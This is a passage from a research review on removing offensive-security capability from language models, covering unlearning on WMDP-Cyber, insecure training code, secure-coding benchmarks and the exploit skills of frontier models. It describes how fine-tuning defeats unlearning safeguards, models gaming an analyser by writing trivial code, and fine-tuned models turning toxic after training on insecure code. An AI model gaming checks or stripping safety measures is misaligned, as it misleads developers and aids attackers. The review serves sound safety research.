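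However, Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can reverse RMU when a model's weights are open. They applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr was made, and then fine-tuned it on the cyber forget set, and its WMDP-Cyber performance recovered. They had already suspected that RMU, which changes only three layers, hides knowledge more than it removes it.

Their test can't quite settle that, because the forget set contains hacking instructions and the model might have learned them afresh. Later experiments are better designed. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), researchers unlearned the biology and cyber material from Zephyr-7B, picked 15 WMDP questions the model could no longer answer, and fine-tuned it on public articles. The attacker in this setup knows the question but not the answer. Common unlearning methods were vulnerable to this attack. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate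 Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,020 of the WMDP-Bio questions and tested it on 255 others. With enough attempts at choosing the learning rate, the attack beat all the well-known methods they tried. If training on one set of questions brings back the answers to a different set, the knowledge was probably in the model all along. That experiment covered only biology, but there is little reason to expect the same methods to work better on hacking.

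An attacker cares how much text and computing it takes to recover the hacking knowledge, not whether the model remembers or relearns it. In security, the text is easy to find. Rathi and Radford review this work and conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it, which is their main argument for filtering before training.

### Newer methods

Researchers keep publishing unlearning methods, and many report WMDP-Cyber scores. They have made some progress on the side effects but very little on relearning.

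Easley and Farquhar changed how the model represents the question instead of disrupting its answer. They trained a classifier to tell from the activations whether a question was about offensive security, then trained the model until the classifier could no longer tell. On Gemma 2 9B, this cut WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 58% to about 37%, with no measurable loss on general computing questions or MMLU. RMU cut accuracy further, to about 34%, but the model's answers often included nonsense. The general computing questions are an easier test than the computer security questions on which the RMU models did badly. Easley and Farquhar also say that their method won't stop someone who can fine-tune the model, and that it may leave the knowledge in the model but prevent the model from expressing it.

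They argued that if 20 in every 128 questions are harmless, a model that had lost only dangerous knowledge should still answer those correctly and guess at the rest. They put the ideal score for Gemma between 30% and 37%, depending on how many of the harmless questions it could answer originally. The same calculation for Zephyr gives 28% to 37%, and RMU left Zephyr at 28.2%, near the bottom of that range. A model that scores 25% has almost certainly lost some knowledge that every administrator needs.

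Yet researchers usually treat a lower score as a better one. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports reducing Zephyr's score from 43.10% to 26.47%, which is indistinguishable from guessing, while lowering its MMLU score by less than a point. The method redirects activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, which could suit a developer who hosts the model and wants to switch the restriction on and off. It offers no protection for an open-weight release, because the person running the model can leave the redirection out. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) describes another method that lowers scores on the cyber questions further than RMU does, with slightly better MMLU results. Its two test models, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, both date from 2023.

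### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to combine filtering with something like unlearning. They tested it on medical knowledge, not hacking, so its relevance to security is indirect.

Glarou and Jaggi took educational web text, removed the most medical documents, which held a fifth of the tokens, and trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made its predictions worse on the most medical part of the removed text. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens of fine-tuning it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

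| Method (largest models) | Added loss on medical questions | Added loss on biology questions | Tokens needed to recover | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Filtering documents with suppression (DETER) | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million | 20× |

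A higher loss means worse answers. Before the attack, RMU looked the most effective of the four, but the attack undid its effect almost as fast as that of filtering alone. The test score straight after unlearning poorly predicts how long the effect will last. DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about three times in the smallest model to twenty times in the largest.

In absolute terms, the protection was still slight. The 2.09 million tokens equal 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and RedSage's curated collection of public security text is about seventy times larger. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning well beyond that point, the DETER model stayed worse than the filtered model on medical questions but ended up level with the token-filtered model.

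Suppression would also make labelling errors more harmful in security. An ordinary filter that mistakes a detection rule for an exploit leaves the rule out of the training data. DETER might also train the model against the rule, as Glarou and Jaggi point out for false positives in general. A classifier would probably make this mistake often with rules like Roth's for Log4Shell.

### What the score says about attacking

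Li and colleagues made weaker claims about their benchmark than others have since. They argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. To support the first claim, they tested Zephyr on 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive to publish. Its scores on these questions and on the public ones were similar, both before and after unlearning. They didn't have a private set of cybersecurity questions to run the same test.

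WMDP-Cyber scores partly track general ability. In the 2024 results, GPT-4 did best on both MMLU (83.4%) and WMDP-Cyber (55.3%), and Zephyr did worst on both. The correlation across the four unmodified models is about 0.9, though four models are far too few to rely on. Yi-34B also scored higher than Mixtral on MMLU but lower on WMDP-Cyber. A model may therefore score higher on WMDP-Cyber mainly because it is better at exams.

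It is certainly a bad measure of who can hack. GPT-4 was only three points ahead of Mixtral on WMDP-Cyber. Yet in Fang and colleagues' experiment GPT-4 exploited most of the vulnerabilities, and the open-weight models exploited none. Easley and Farquhar's 58% for Gemma 2 9B is higher than GPT-4's score, and nobody would conclude from this that a nine-billion-parameter model was the better hacker. (The two teams scored their models differently, which may account for some of the gap.)

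A model can also get better at attacks without getting better at answering questions. Alias Robotics' small model, for example, became much better at security challenges but worse at extracting facts from vulnerability findings. An agent working on a real machine can look up a forgotten command or try several versions until one works, while a multiple-choice test allows one attempt and no tools.

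This matters for the large group of questions about reading code. Someone who understands programs can answer many of them without having read an exploit, so it is slightly puzzling that RMU lowers scores on them. The most likely explanation is that the questions resemble the forget set and so trigger the disruption, while the model can still read code. If so, an unlearned model might fail a question about a flawed function but still find the same flaw when a programmer asks it to tidy up the code. The computer science scores, which barely changed, are consistent with this explanation, but Li and colleagues didn't test it.

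The disruption might have one advantage over filtering, which does little once an attacker supplies the missing text in the prompt. Like the circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues added to their filtered models, RMU might make a model worse at using an exploit writeup that an attacker pastes in. It would presumably also make the model worse at using a security advisory, and an administrator who pastes one in is less likely than an attacker to know how to get around the disruption.

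Having the models attack real systems before and after unlearning would answer these questions, but it would have been pointless with the models of 2024. If open-weight models of that generation could exploit nothing, RMU had no practical attack ability to remove, and Zephyr's fall from 44% to 28% meant only that it answered fewer questions correctly. A practical test such as CyberGym, in which an agent has to reproduce real vulnerabilities, can show a loss only in a model that passes some of it before unlearning.

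## Vulnerable code in The Stack and in Copilot's output

Unlearning aims to make a model worse at attacking computer systems. A developer may also want the model to write safer programs, and one proposal is to filter insecure code out of its training data. A lot of public code contains flaws that its authors never noticed, and a model that learns from it may repeat them. For example, the bookshop's basket program accepts an order for minus one book, and a model trained on many programs like it might write code with the same flaw.

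A filter for insecure code looks for different things than a filter for attack material, as the bookshop documents show.

| Document | Filter for attack material | Filter for insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| The flawed basket program | Keeps it | Removes it |
| The script that places fraudulent orders | Removes it | Keeps it, unless the script has flaws of its own |
| The patch | Might remove it, because it reveals the flaw | Keeps the corrected version |
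| The CVE entry | Removes it, if the filter works by topic | Keeps it, and may use it to find the flawed program |
| The programming course, which quotes the flawed line | Probably keeps it | Removes it, if the filter scans code and ignores the text around it |

(Malware scanners look for programs that somebody wrote to do harm, so they belong with the filters for attack material.)

To remove flawed code from a corpus, a developer has to know which code is flawed, and CVE entries and patches are the best public record of that. A filter that removes security material deletes this record and leaves the flawed code in place. The developer could remove the flawed code first and the security documents afterwards, but the model would then see neither the mistakes nor an explanation of them.

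### Copilot in 2021

In June 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. It ran on an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub, and GitHub warned that some of this code was insecure and that Copilot might repeat the insecure patterns. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, measured how often this happened.

For "Asleep at the Keyboard?", researchers wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where the obvious next lines could contain a known type of flaw. Most of the types came from a published list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. Copilot suggested up to 25 completions for each program. The researchers discarded those that wouldn't compile and checked the rest with CodeQL, a GitHub tool that searches code for flaws, or by hand where CodeQL couldn't. About 40% of the 1,689 remaining programs were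 vulnerable.

Ordinary Copilot users probably saw a lower rate, because the researchers chose situations that invite mistakes. But they looked for only one type of flaw in each program and counted it only if it was definitely there. They didn't check whether the programs worked. Copilot has changed its models since, so the 40% is now mainly of historical interest, but the researchers' explanation still applies. A model trained to predict code continues a program in the most likely way, which isn't always the safest, and the existing code influences what it writes next.

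### Generated code in 2025 and 2026

In newer benchmarks, models write whole features or applications, which testers then attack. In BaxBench, a model writes the server side of a web application and testers run exploits against it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving generated code, reports that the exploits succeeded against about half of the programs that otherwise worked.

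*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced another benchmark, SusVibes, built from 186 feature requests that human programmers had once implemented with vulnerable code. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of the requests but secure code for only 11.8%. When Kadam ran the benchmark on current models, frontier agents still wrote working but insecure code for about four requests in ten. The gap between working and secure code has therefore narrowed only slightly, although Kadam also found that more capable models write more secure code overall.

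The harshest results come from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages. In each task, an agent rewrites a function, a file or a larger part of a project that once contained the vulnerability. The instructions describe what the code should do and never mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the code works and whether a known attack succeeds against it.

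Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but secure, working code for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it avoided a given vulnerability at all three task sizes in only about 12% of cases. The researchers then gave four of the agents one extra sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working code | Working and secure | Working and secure, with the reminder |
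|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder helped three of the four models a great deal, so these models had learned more about security than their earlier solutions showed. Even with the reminder, most of their solutions failed.

The type of flaw mattered too. Without the reminder, the six agents together avoided memory errors in 34.3% of attempts, but avoided leaking information in only 0.7%. Careful coding includes checking that a number fits the space reserved for it, but an agent can't tell from the code which customers may see which records, because somebody has to decide that.

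These percentages overstate the risk in everyday programming, because Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects. Some of Fable 5's failures were rejections by Anthropic's content-safety system rather than bad code. Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helped to write the tests, though it ranked in the middle of the models tested. The scores can't be compared with the 40% from 2021, because the earlier scenarios were much smaller and nobody checked whether the code worked.

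### Copied flaws

If models write flawed code because they learned from it, a filter could help. The most direct evidence comes from the 120 failed attempts, 20 per model, that security experts on Wu and colleagues' team examined. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, and Fable 5 produced more word-for-word copies than any other model. The agents had no network access, so they almost certainly remembered this code from training. A filter that replaced the old version with the patched one might have prevented some of these failures. The experts looked only at failures, so their audit doesn't show how often models succeed because they remember the patched version.

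Agents also copy flaws from code they are reading. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from real C and C++ projects at places where there had once been a memory flaw, then asked agents to fill the gap. They made two versions of each of 20 tasks, one where similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safety check and one where it didn't.

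When the surrounding code was secure, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw and produced a project that compiled in 91% of attempts. When it was insecure, the model did so in 42%. The average drop across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points. Telling the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap but did not close it for any model. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new web application next to unrelated ones. On average, three models did 3.4 points worse next to insecure applications than with no other applications present, and 4.4 points better next to secure ones.

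A training filter can't remove this second source of flaws, because the code enters the model's context when somebody uses the model. An agent trained without any examples of an unsafe function could still copy one from the project it was working on, and perhaps more readily if it had never learned why the function was unsafe.

### Auditing The Stack v2

The Stack v2 is the best-known open collection of code for training models. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) puts its size at about 900 billion tokens in more than 600 languages. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) searched the collection for files that had since been fixed.

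The researchers looked for flawed files by checking their change histories rather than scanning the code. Each file in the collection comes with a fingerprint, a short string calculated from its exact contents. The researchers looked up these fingerprints in World of Code, an archive that covers most public projects and their histories, and found every recorded change that had replaced one of the files with a newer version. They then searched the programmers' notes on those changes for CVE numbers and words such as "fix" and "bug".

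| | Full collection | Cleaned version |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 583 million | 87 million |
| Files with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of those replaced in a bug fix | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Share of bug-fix files whose fix named a CVE | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The percentages come from samples. Jahanshahi and Mockus also did a complete count for the cleaned version, from which the makers of the collection had removed near-duplicates and low-quality files. They found 19,944 files that had a newer version fixing a known vulnerability, and the fixes included 6,947 different CVE numbers. The estimate from the sampled percentages is about 24,000 files, which is reasonably close. The same method gives an estimate of roughly 400,000 files for the full collection.

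Most of the repairs were made well before The Stack v2 came out in 2024, with a median date of June 2020. Old versions survive partly because programmers copy files from one project to another, and the copy keeps its flaw after the original project has fixed it. The count isn't an exact measure of how many repairs the collection lacked, because the collection may also contain the corrected file from another project.

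The method misses many vulnerabilities. The title of Apache's own Log4j fix mentioned neither a CVE number nor a flaw, and a fix like that could escape the search. Most flaws never get a CVE number. The method also catches some harmless files, because a change that fixes a vulnerability may touch several files when only one was vulnerable. The researchers checked 20 of the changes they had classed as bug fixes and found three that weren't clearly fixes, but 20 is too few for a reliable error rate, and the check didn't focus on fixes that named a CVE.

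A filter based on this audit would affect only 19,944 files, about one in 4,400 of the cleaned version. Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing old files with their newer versions, so the model would lose hardly any text. It is unclear whether this would make the model's code safer, since according to them the link between flaws in the training data and flaws in the output has not yet been tested directly.

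### Why flaw detectors mislabel code

To find flaws that nobody has fixed yet, a developer would have to use a static analyser, which examines code without running it. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran the analyser Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from public projects. It flagged 6,965 of them, about one in 16. This is hundreds of times higher than the rate of files with known CVE fixes in the cleaned Stack, partly because Bandit flags bad practices as well as proven vulnerabilities. The flagged code included outdated encryption functions, passwords written into the code, and web requests without a time limit.

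There were too many flagged functions to check by hand, and Xia and Alalfi acknowledge that some were harmless. An analyser matches patterns, and the same pattern can be safe in one program and dangerous in another. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a short C program that asks how many items are on a shopping list and reserves memory for that number without checking it. Somebody who types minus one can make the program treat the number as enormous. That would be a vulnerability on a public server, but in a student's exercise it would affect only the student. It is often impossible to tell from a file in a training corpus which kind of program it came from.

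Analysers also miss flaws that depend on something outside the file. A function that shows a customer's order may be safe if another part of the program has already checked who is asking, but the function looks the same if no part checks. The flaws that current agents almost never avoid, such as information leaks, are mostly of this kind, so an analyser would be least useful for the code that models write worst.

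Tests that search for particular text are even less reliable. Wu and colleagues found that many tests in an existing vulnerability test collection searched the program's text without running an attack. Code could pass some of them with the right comment added and the vulnerability still in place. The researchers had to write new tests for every vulnerability they used. A filter built on text-search tests would keep flawed code whose author had described it as secure.

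Filtering with Bandit removed only 6% of the functions, but these are concentrated in code that runs commands, queries databases, stores passwords and communicates with other machines. If some of them are careful code that Bandit wrongly flagged, the model loses good examples where it needs them most, while the flaws that analysers miss stay in the corpus.

### Training on cleaner code

Xia and Alalfi then trained two small models, one on all the functions and one on the 106,846 that Bandit had passed. They gave each model five descriptions of functions that are easy to write insecurely, such as one that runs a command or one that looks up a user in a database. They judged the output by hand and with Bandit.

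Both models wrote mostly nonsense. For the command-running function, each produced a long series of nearly identical checks and never ran a command. The database function was the only one where both came close enough to compare. The model trained on all the data pasted the username into the database query, which lets an attacker rewrite the query. The model trained on cleaned data used placeholders, the standard protection, but used too many for the code to work without repair.

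The researchers call this weak evidence that cleaning makes code safer, which is fair because the evidence amounts to one function. They also conclude that cleaning didn't reduce correctness, but both models rarely write correct code, so comparing them can't establish this. Both were built on CodeT5, a published code model. If the researchers started from its trained weights, as they seem to have done, both models had already learned from unfiltered code, and the experiment tested only the effect of cleaning the data used in the last stage of training.

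Other researchers have fine-tuned models on selected code or rewarded them for producing code that passes an analyser. Kadam re-tested several such training methods, along with methods that don't change the model, and compared them all with simply having the model write several versions and keeping the one an analyser rates best. The training methods beat this simple approach only on the number of problems that the analysers reported. Among the techniques that Kadam compared directly, those aimed at security reduced the number of reported problems far more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

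Some studies also report models that learned to pass the analyser's checks by writing trivial code. A developer who uses Bandit both to clean a corpus and to measure the result runs a similar risk, because the model may only have learned to avoid what Bandit recognises. Kadam's review has a single author, who used language models to screen the studies and checked their decisions himself, so others should repeat the comparison. It still suggests that cleaning would have to improve security more than giving an unchanged model several attempts does, a comparison Xia and Alalfi didn't make.

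### Recognising a flaw and writing one

Defenders want a model that never writes vulnerabilities but readily spots them in other people's code. Filtering flawed code out of the training data might reduce the vulnerabilities a model writes but also make it worse at spotting them. Xia and Alalfi didn't test whether their cleaned model had become worse at spotting flaws, and it was too weak for such a test to mean much.

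Current models can often recognize insecure code but still write it. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review the insecure code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked to explain their choice, the agents pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's account of its own choices isn't always accurate, but here it fits the experiment. These results, along with the large effect of a one-sentence reminder, suggest that much of the insecurity comes from models not using what they know. Removing flawed examples from the training data might take away some of that knowledge without fixing the habit. A developer could instead add a separate review step, which would leave the model's knowledge intact but miss about 30% of the flaws.

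Training on patches is another way to keep the knowledge. If a training example shows a flawed function, explains the flaw and ends with the corrected version, the model is trained to repair code and predicts the safe version last. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest using the fixes they found to train models that specialise in repairs. But as with the Log4Shell patch, a model can also learn the attack from the same pair of functions. If a developer deletes the flawed version to keep attackers from learning it, programmers also lose the example of what to avoid.

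Rathi and Radford's loss masking might ease this conflict, because the model would read the flawed lines as context for the explanation and the repair without being trained to generate them. The method would still need a detector to find the lines, and it would not stop an attacker from using what the model had learned by reading them.

How the surrounding text presents flawed code may matter as much as whether the code is there. Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them on conversations in which the assistant's answers contained code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later paper that builds on the experiment, reports that the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also behaved in toxic and harmful ways when asked about unrelated subjects. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

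In the control conditions, models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, so training on code was not itself the cause. Neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational, so flawed code alone doesn't explain the result. One plausible reading is that a model learns something about the kind of assistant that gives users vulnerable code without saying so, which it doesn't learn when a teacher supplies the same code as an example.

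This experiment used fine-tuning on conversations, so it provides little direct evidence about pretraining, where flawed code appears in repositories rather than in answers to users. It is more relevant to mid-training and later tuning, when developers often use question-and-answer data, some of it written by other models. A developer who collected coding answers for these stages without checking them could include many unlabelled flawed ones. A static analyser might be worth using there even with a high error rate, since the set is small enough for a person or a stronger model to review what it flags.

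The control condition is also evidence against filters that remove the explanation and keep the code. Xia and Alalfi stripped every comment from their functions before training, which would have removed a note such as "insecure, for demonstration only". A topic filter for attack material would do something similar on a larger scale, deleting the writeups and advisories that identify code as flawed but leaving the code in the corpus.

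## Claude Mythos Preview: whether hacking skill follows from coding skill

An agent that can review its own code for flaws can also review other people's, and many attacks start that way. Most cyber filters would fail if a model that writes and reasons about code well enough could also find and exploit flaws without being taught to. The main evidence for this possibility is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could start securing important software before similar models became common.

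In the company's account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They call the hacking skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and say the same improvements made the model better at patching.

A model can see many exploits and writeups in training even if its developer never deliberately trained it to hack, because the web is full of them. Anthropic's statement is compatible with that. A filter would be useless only if a model that had never seen such material became about as good at attacking as one that had, and Anthropic doesn't claim this.

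### Four skills and their tests

Hacking involves several skills, and a filter might weaken one without affecting another. They include vulnerability reproduction, exploit development, finding flaws that nobody has described, and multi-step intrusion, which means going from a first foothold in a network to control of the whole network, usually through several machines.

| Skill | Test | What the model starts with | What counts as success |
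|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Anthropic's own searches | A program and its source code | A real flaw that nobody had reported |
| Vulnerability reproduction | CyberGym | Source code and a description of a known flaw | An input that triggers the flaw |
| Exploit development | ExploitBench | A vulnerable program and the patch that fixed it | Up to 16 separate capabilities, the highest being to run any code |
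| Exploit development | ExploitGym | Source code, compiled program, description and a working trigger | Running forbidden code and fetching a hidden string with it |
| Multi-step intrusion | The Last Ones | A foothold in a simulated company network | 32 steps, ending in control of the network |

CyberGym uses known flaws in real software. The model must construct an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched one. It has the source code but no compiled program to experiment on. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on its own models, criticises parts of this design and says that some flaw descriptions are vague or wrong. Since a crash is enough to pass, a model with a high score may still be unable to do anything useful with the flaw.

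ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, continues past the point where CyberGym stops. It uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The benchmark splits an exploit into 16 capabilities in five tiers (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). In the lowest tiers, the model only has to reach the flaw and trigger it. In the higher tiers, it must read and write memory that should be out of bounds, then break out of V8's sandbox (a barrier that keeps a bug in one web page from spreading further into the browser), and finally run code of its choice. Software checks every capability automatically. For the upper tiers, it replays the exploit with the memory laid out differently each time, so an exploit that depends on one fixed address fails. A model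 earns credit for each capability, so it can get a respectable score without completing any exploit.

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. The model gets two hours per vulnerability. The basic version disables some of the defences that a real attacker would face.

### What Mythos Preview did

Anthropic used a simple setup to search for new flaws. The team put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, started the model as a coding agent and asked it, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the team gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain something interesting. Another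 copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

Anthropic says the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than \$20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete working exploit by morning.

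Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, had already found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked, including in the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview differed in how well it could exploit them. The programming and CyberGym scores in the next table come from *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a post on Hugging Face's forum, and the rest come from the two Anthropic posts and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

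| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, a programming test | 53.4% | 77.8% |
| CyberGym | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| Working exploits for patched Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, flaws exploited out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, flaws exploited completely out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

Programming improved by 24 points and reproduction by 17, while exploit development went from almost nothing to a level an attacker could rely on. The pattern was the same in another of Anthropic's tests, which used about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 crashes, all but one of them in the two mildest of five grades. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in those two grades, more than twice as many, and took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

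A sudden jump like this can come from gradual improvement in the model. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps, all of which must work. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of its exploits. One that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Moderate gains in general skill could therefore produce a thirtyfold gain in finished exploits, as Anthropic's explanation requires. But specific practice at some of the steps would produce the same jump.

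The model found a flaw in virtual-machine software, which cloud companies use to keep their customers' programs apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit. The Firefox figures come from a stripped-down test program without the browser's process sandbox or other layers of defence.

### What outsiders could check

In April, outsiders could inspect very little of the search for new flaws. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published hashes, short codes calculated from secret documents, which will let it prove later that it already had them. You can't tell from a hash whether the document is any good, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the files could in principle be empty. Professional security contractors hired by Anthropic also reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of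 them.

The benchmark results are better supported. Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench itself but gave the results and full transcripts to the benchmark's makers, who verified them. AISI did its own testing. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. AISI found the clearest improvement in such multi-step attacks. It also found that the model couldn't reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

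Outsiders confirmed much of what the model could do, but none of these tests shows where those abilities came from. To check the claim about their origin, somebody would need to see the training data and the list of tasks the model was trained on.

Carlini and colleagues' own observations support both answers. Zero-day vulnerabilities are previously unknown, so they cannot have been in the training data, and finding them takes more than memory. Cheng and colleagues tested the model on 12 attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), all made public after its training data ended, and it reproduced the theft in every case. For one V8 flaw, it built a more reliable exploit than any publicly known. One of the benchmark's makers and another expert had privately discussed the same plan and dismissed it as too complex.

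On the other hand, when the team asked for exploits of some known Linux flaws, the model in a few cases referred to published walkthroughs. The post's conclusion credits language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" as well as intelligence and thoroughness. It also says that Mythos Preview's exploits chain together well-understood techniques, even when the flaws and combinations are new, and that most human exploit writers work the same way. A filter would remove the writeups and exploit code that contain those techniques. The tests of Mythos Preview don't show whether the model needed to read about the techniques before it could combine them, or could have worked them out from knowing how processors and memory behave.

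### Xiaomi's reproduction practice

Xiaomi published the mixture of tasks it used to train MiMo-V2.6, which provides evidence that practice matters. The model has two versions, Pro with about a trillion parameters and Flash with 310 billion. In the RL stage, 68% of the tasks were programming and only 4% were cybersecurity. The rest covered design, general tool use and following long contexts.

In every cyber task, the model had to reproduce a vulnerability. Xiaomi regards this as the foundation of exploit development, and no other security task has as many readily available examples. OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs and records the failures, supplies tens of thousands of manually confirmed flaws. For each one, the model received the source code, a compiled copy of the program, and a description giving the exact type of flaw and the function where the crash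 should occur. Unlike a model tested on CyberGym, it could run the program and observe the result.

Designing the reward was the difficult part. A large program may crash in dozens of ways, so a model rewarded for any crash would learn to look for the easiest. Xiaomi's rule was

R = 1 if the crash has both the right type and the right location, and R = 0 otherwise

A program checks both against the original crash report, which takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time. The team rejected CyberGym's method of comparing the vulnerable and patched versions because an incomplete patch makes correct answers fail, and unrelated changes between the versions can alter the result. It also rejected a language model judge because the verdict on the same input varied between runs.

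The model made 16 attempts at each task. Training then made the steps in attempt *i* more or less likely according to

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

where R̄ is the average reward over the 16. If four attempts succeed, R̄ is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. The team discarded tasks on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, since there was nothing to compare. (Further adjustments penalised wordy answers and faulty tool calls.) Each training step used 1,568 tasks. If 4% of them were cyber tasks, that is about 63 tasks and 1,000 attempts per step. The whole RL stage for the Pro model, including all the programming, cost \$2.6 million.

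Xiaomi's results are below, in percent, with its figures for three closed models. Xiaomi repaired faulty CyberGym tasks before running the test, so its CyberGym scores can't be compared with Mythos Preview's 83.1%.

| Model | DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | CyberGym, repaired | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 19.0 | 1.5 | 40.0 | 0.2 | 16.6 |
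| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 67.9 | 28.8 | 95.1 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 71.9 | 34.9 | 94.0 | 17.8 | 47.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.0 | 42.4 | – | 28.4 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0 | 49.0 | – | 22.1 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.0 | 39.9 | – | 30.3 | 78.5 |

Between versions 2.5 and 2.6, Xiaomi's Pro model went from 40% to 94% on reproduction, and from zero to 80.2% on the company's private cyber test. Some of this must come from the cyber practice, but the model's programming also improved greatly. Xiaomi also added a stage after RL in which the model learned from several specialised teachers. No version of MiMo-V2.6 had the programming practice without the cyber practice, so nobody can say how much the 4% contributed.

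Li, W and colleagues (2026), in *Feyospace-v1*, also raised the CyberGym scores of three open-weight models by fine-tuning them on a mixture of mostly security tasks. This is further evidence that practice makes models better at reproducing vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show whether they became better at building exploits.

### Do exploit scores follow programming scores?

Hacking scores broadly track coding scores across the six models in Xiaomi's table. ExploitBench scores have a correlation of about 0.85 with Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores and about 0.7 with DeepSWE scores. Six models are too few for much confidence, particularly as three come from the same company. WMDP-Cyber scores tracked general exam scores in a similar way, but ExploitBench measures something much closer to an attack.

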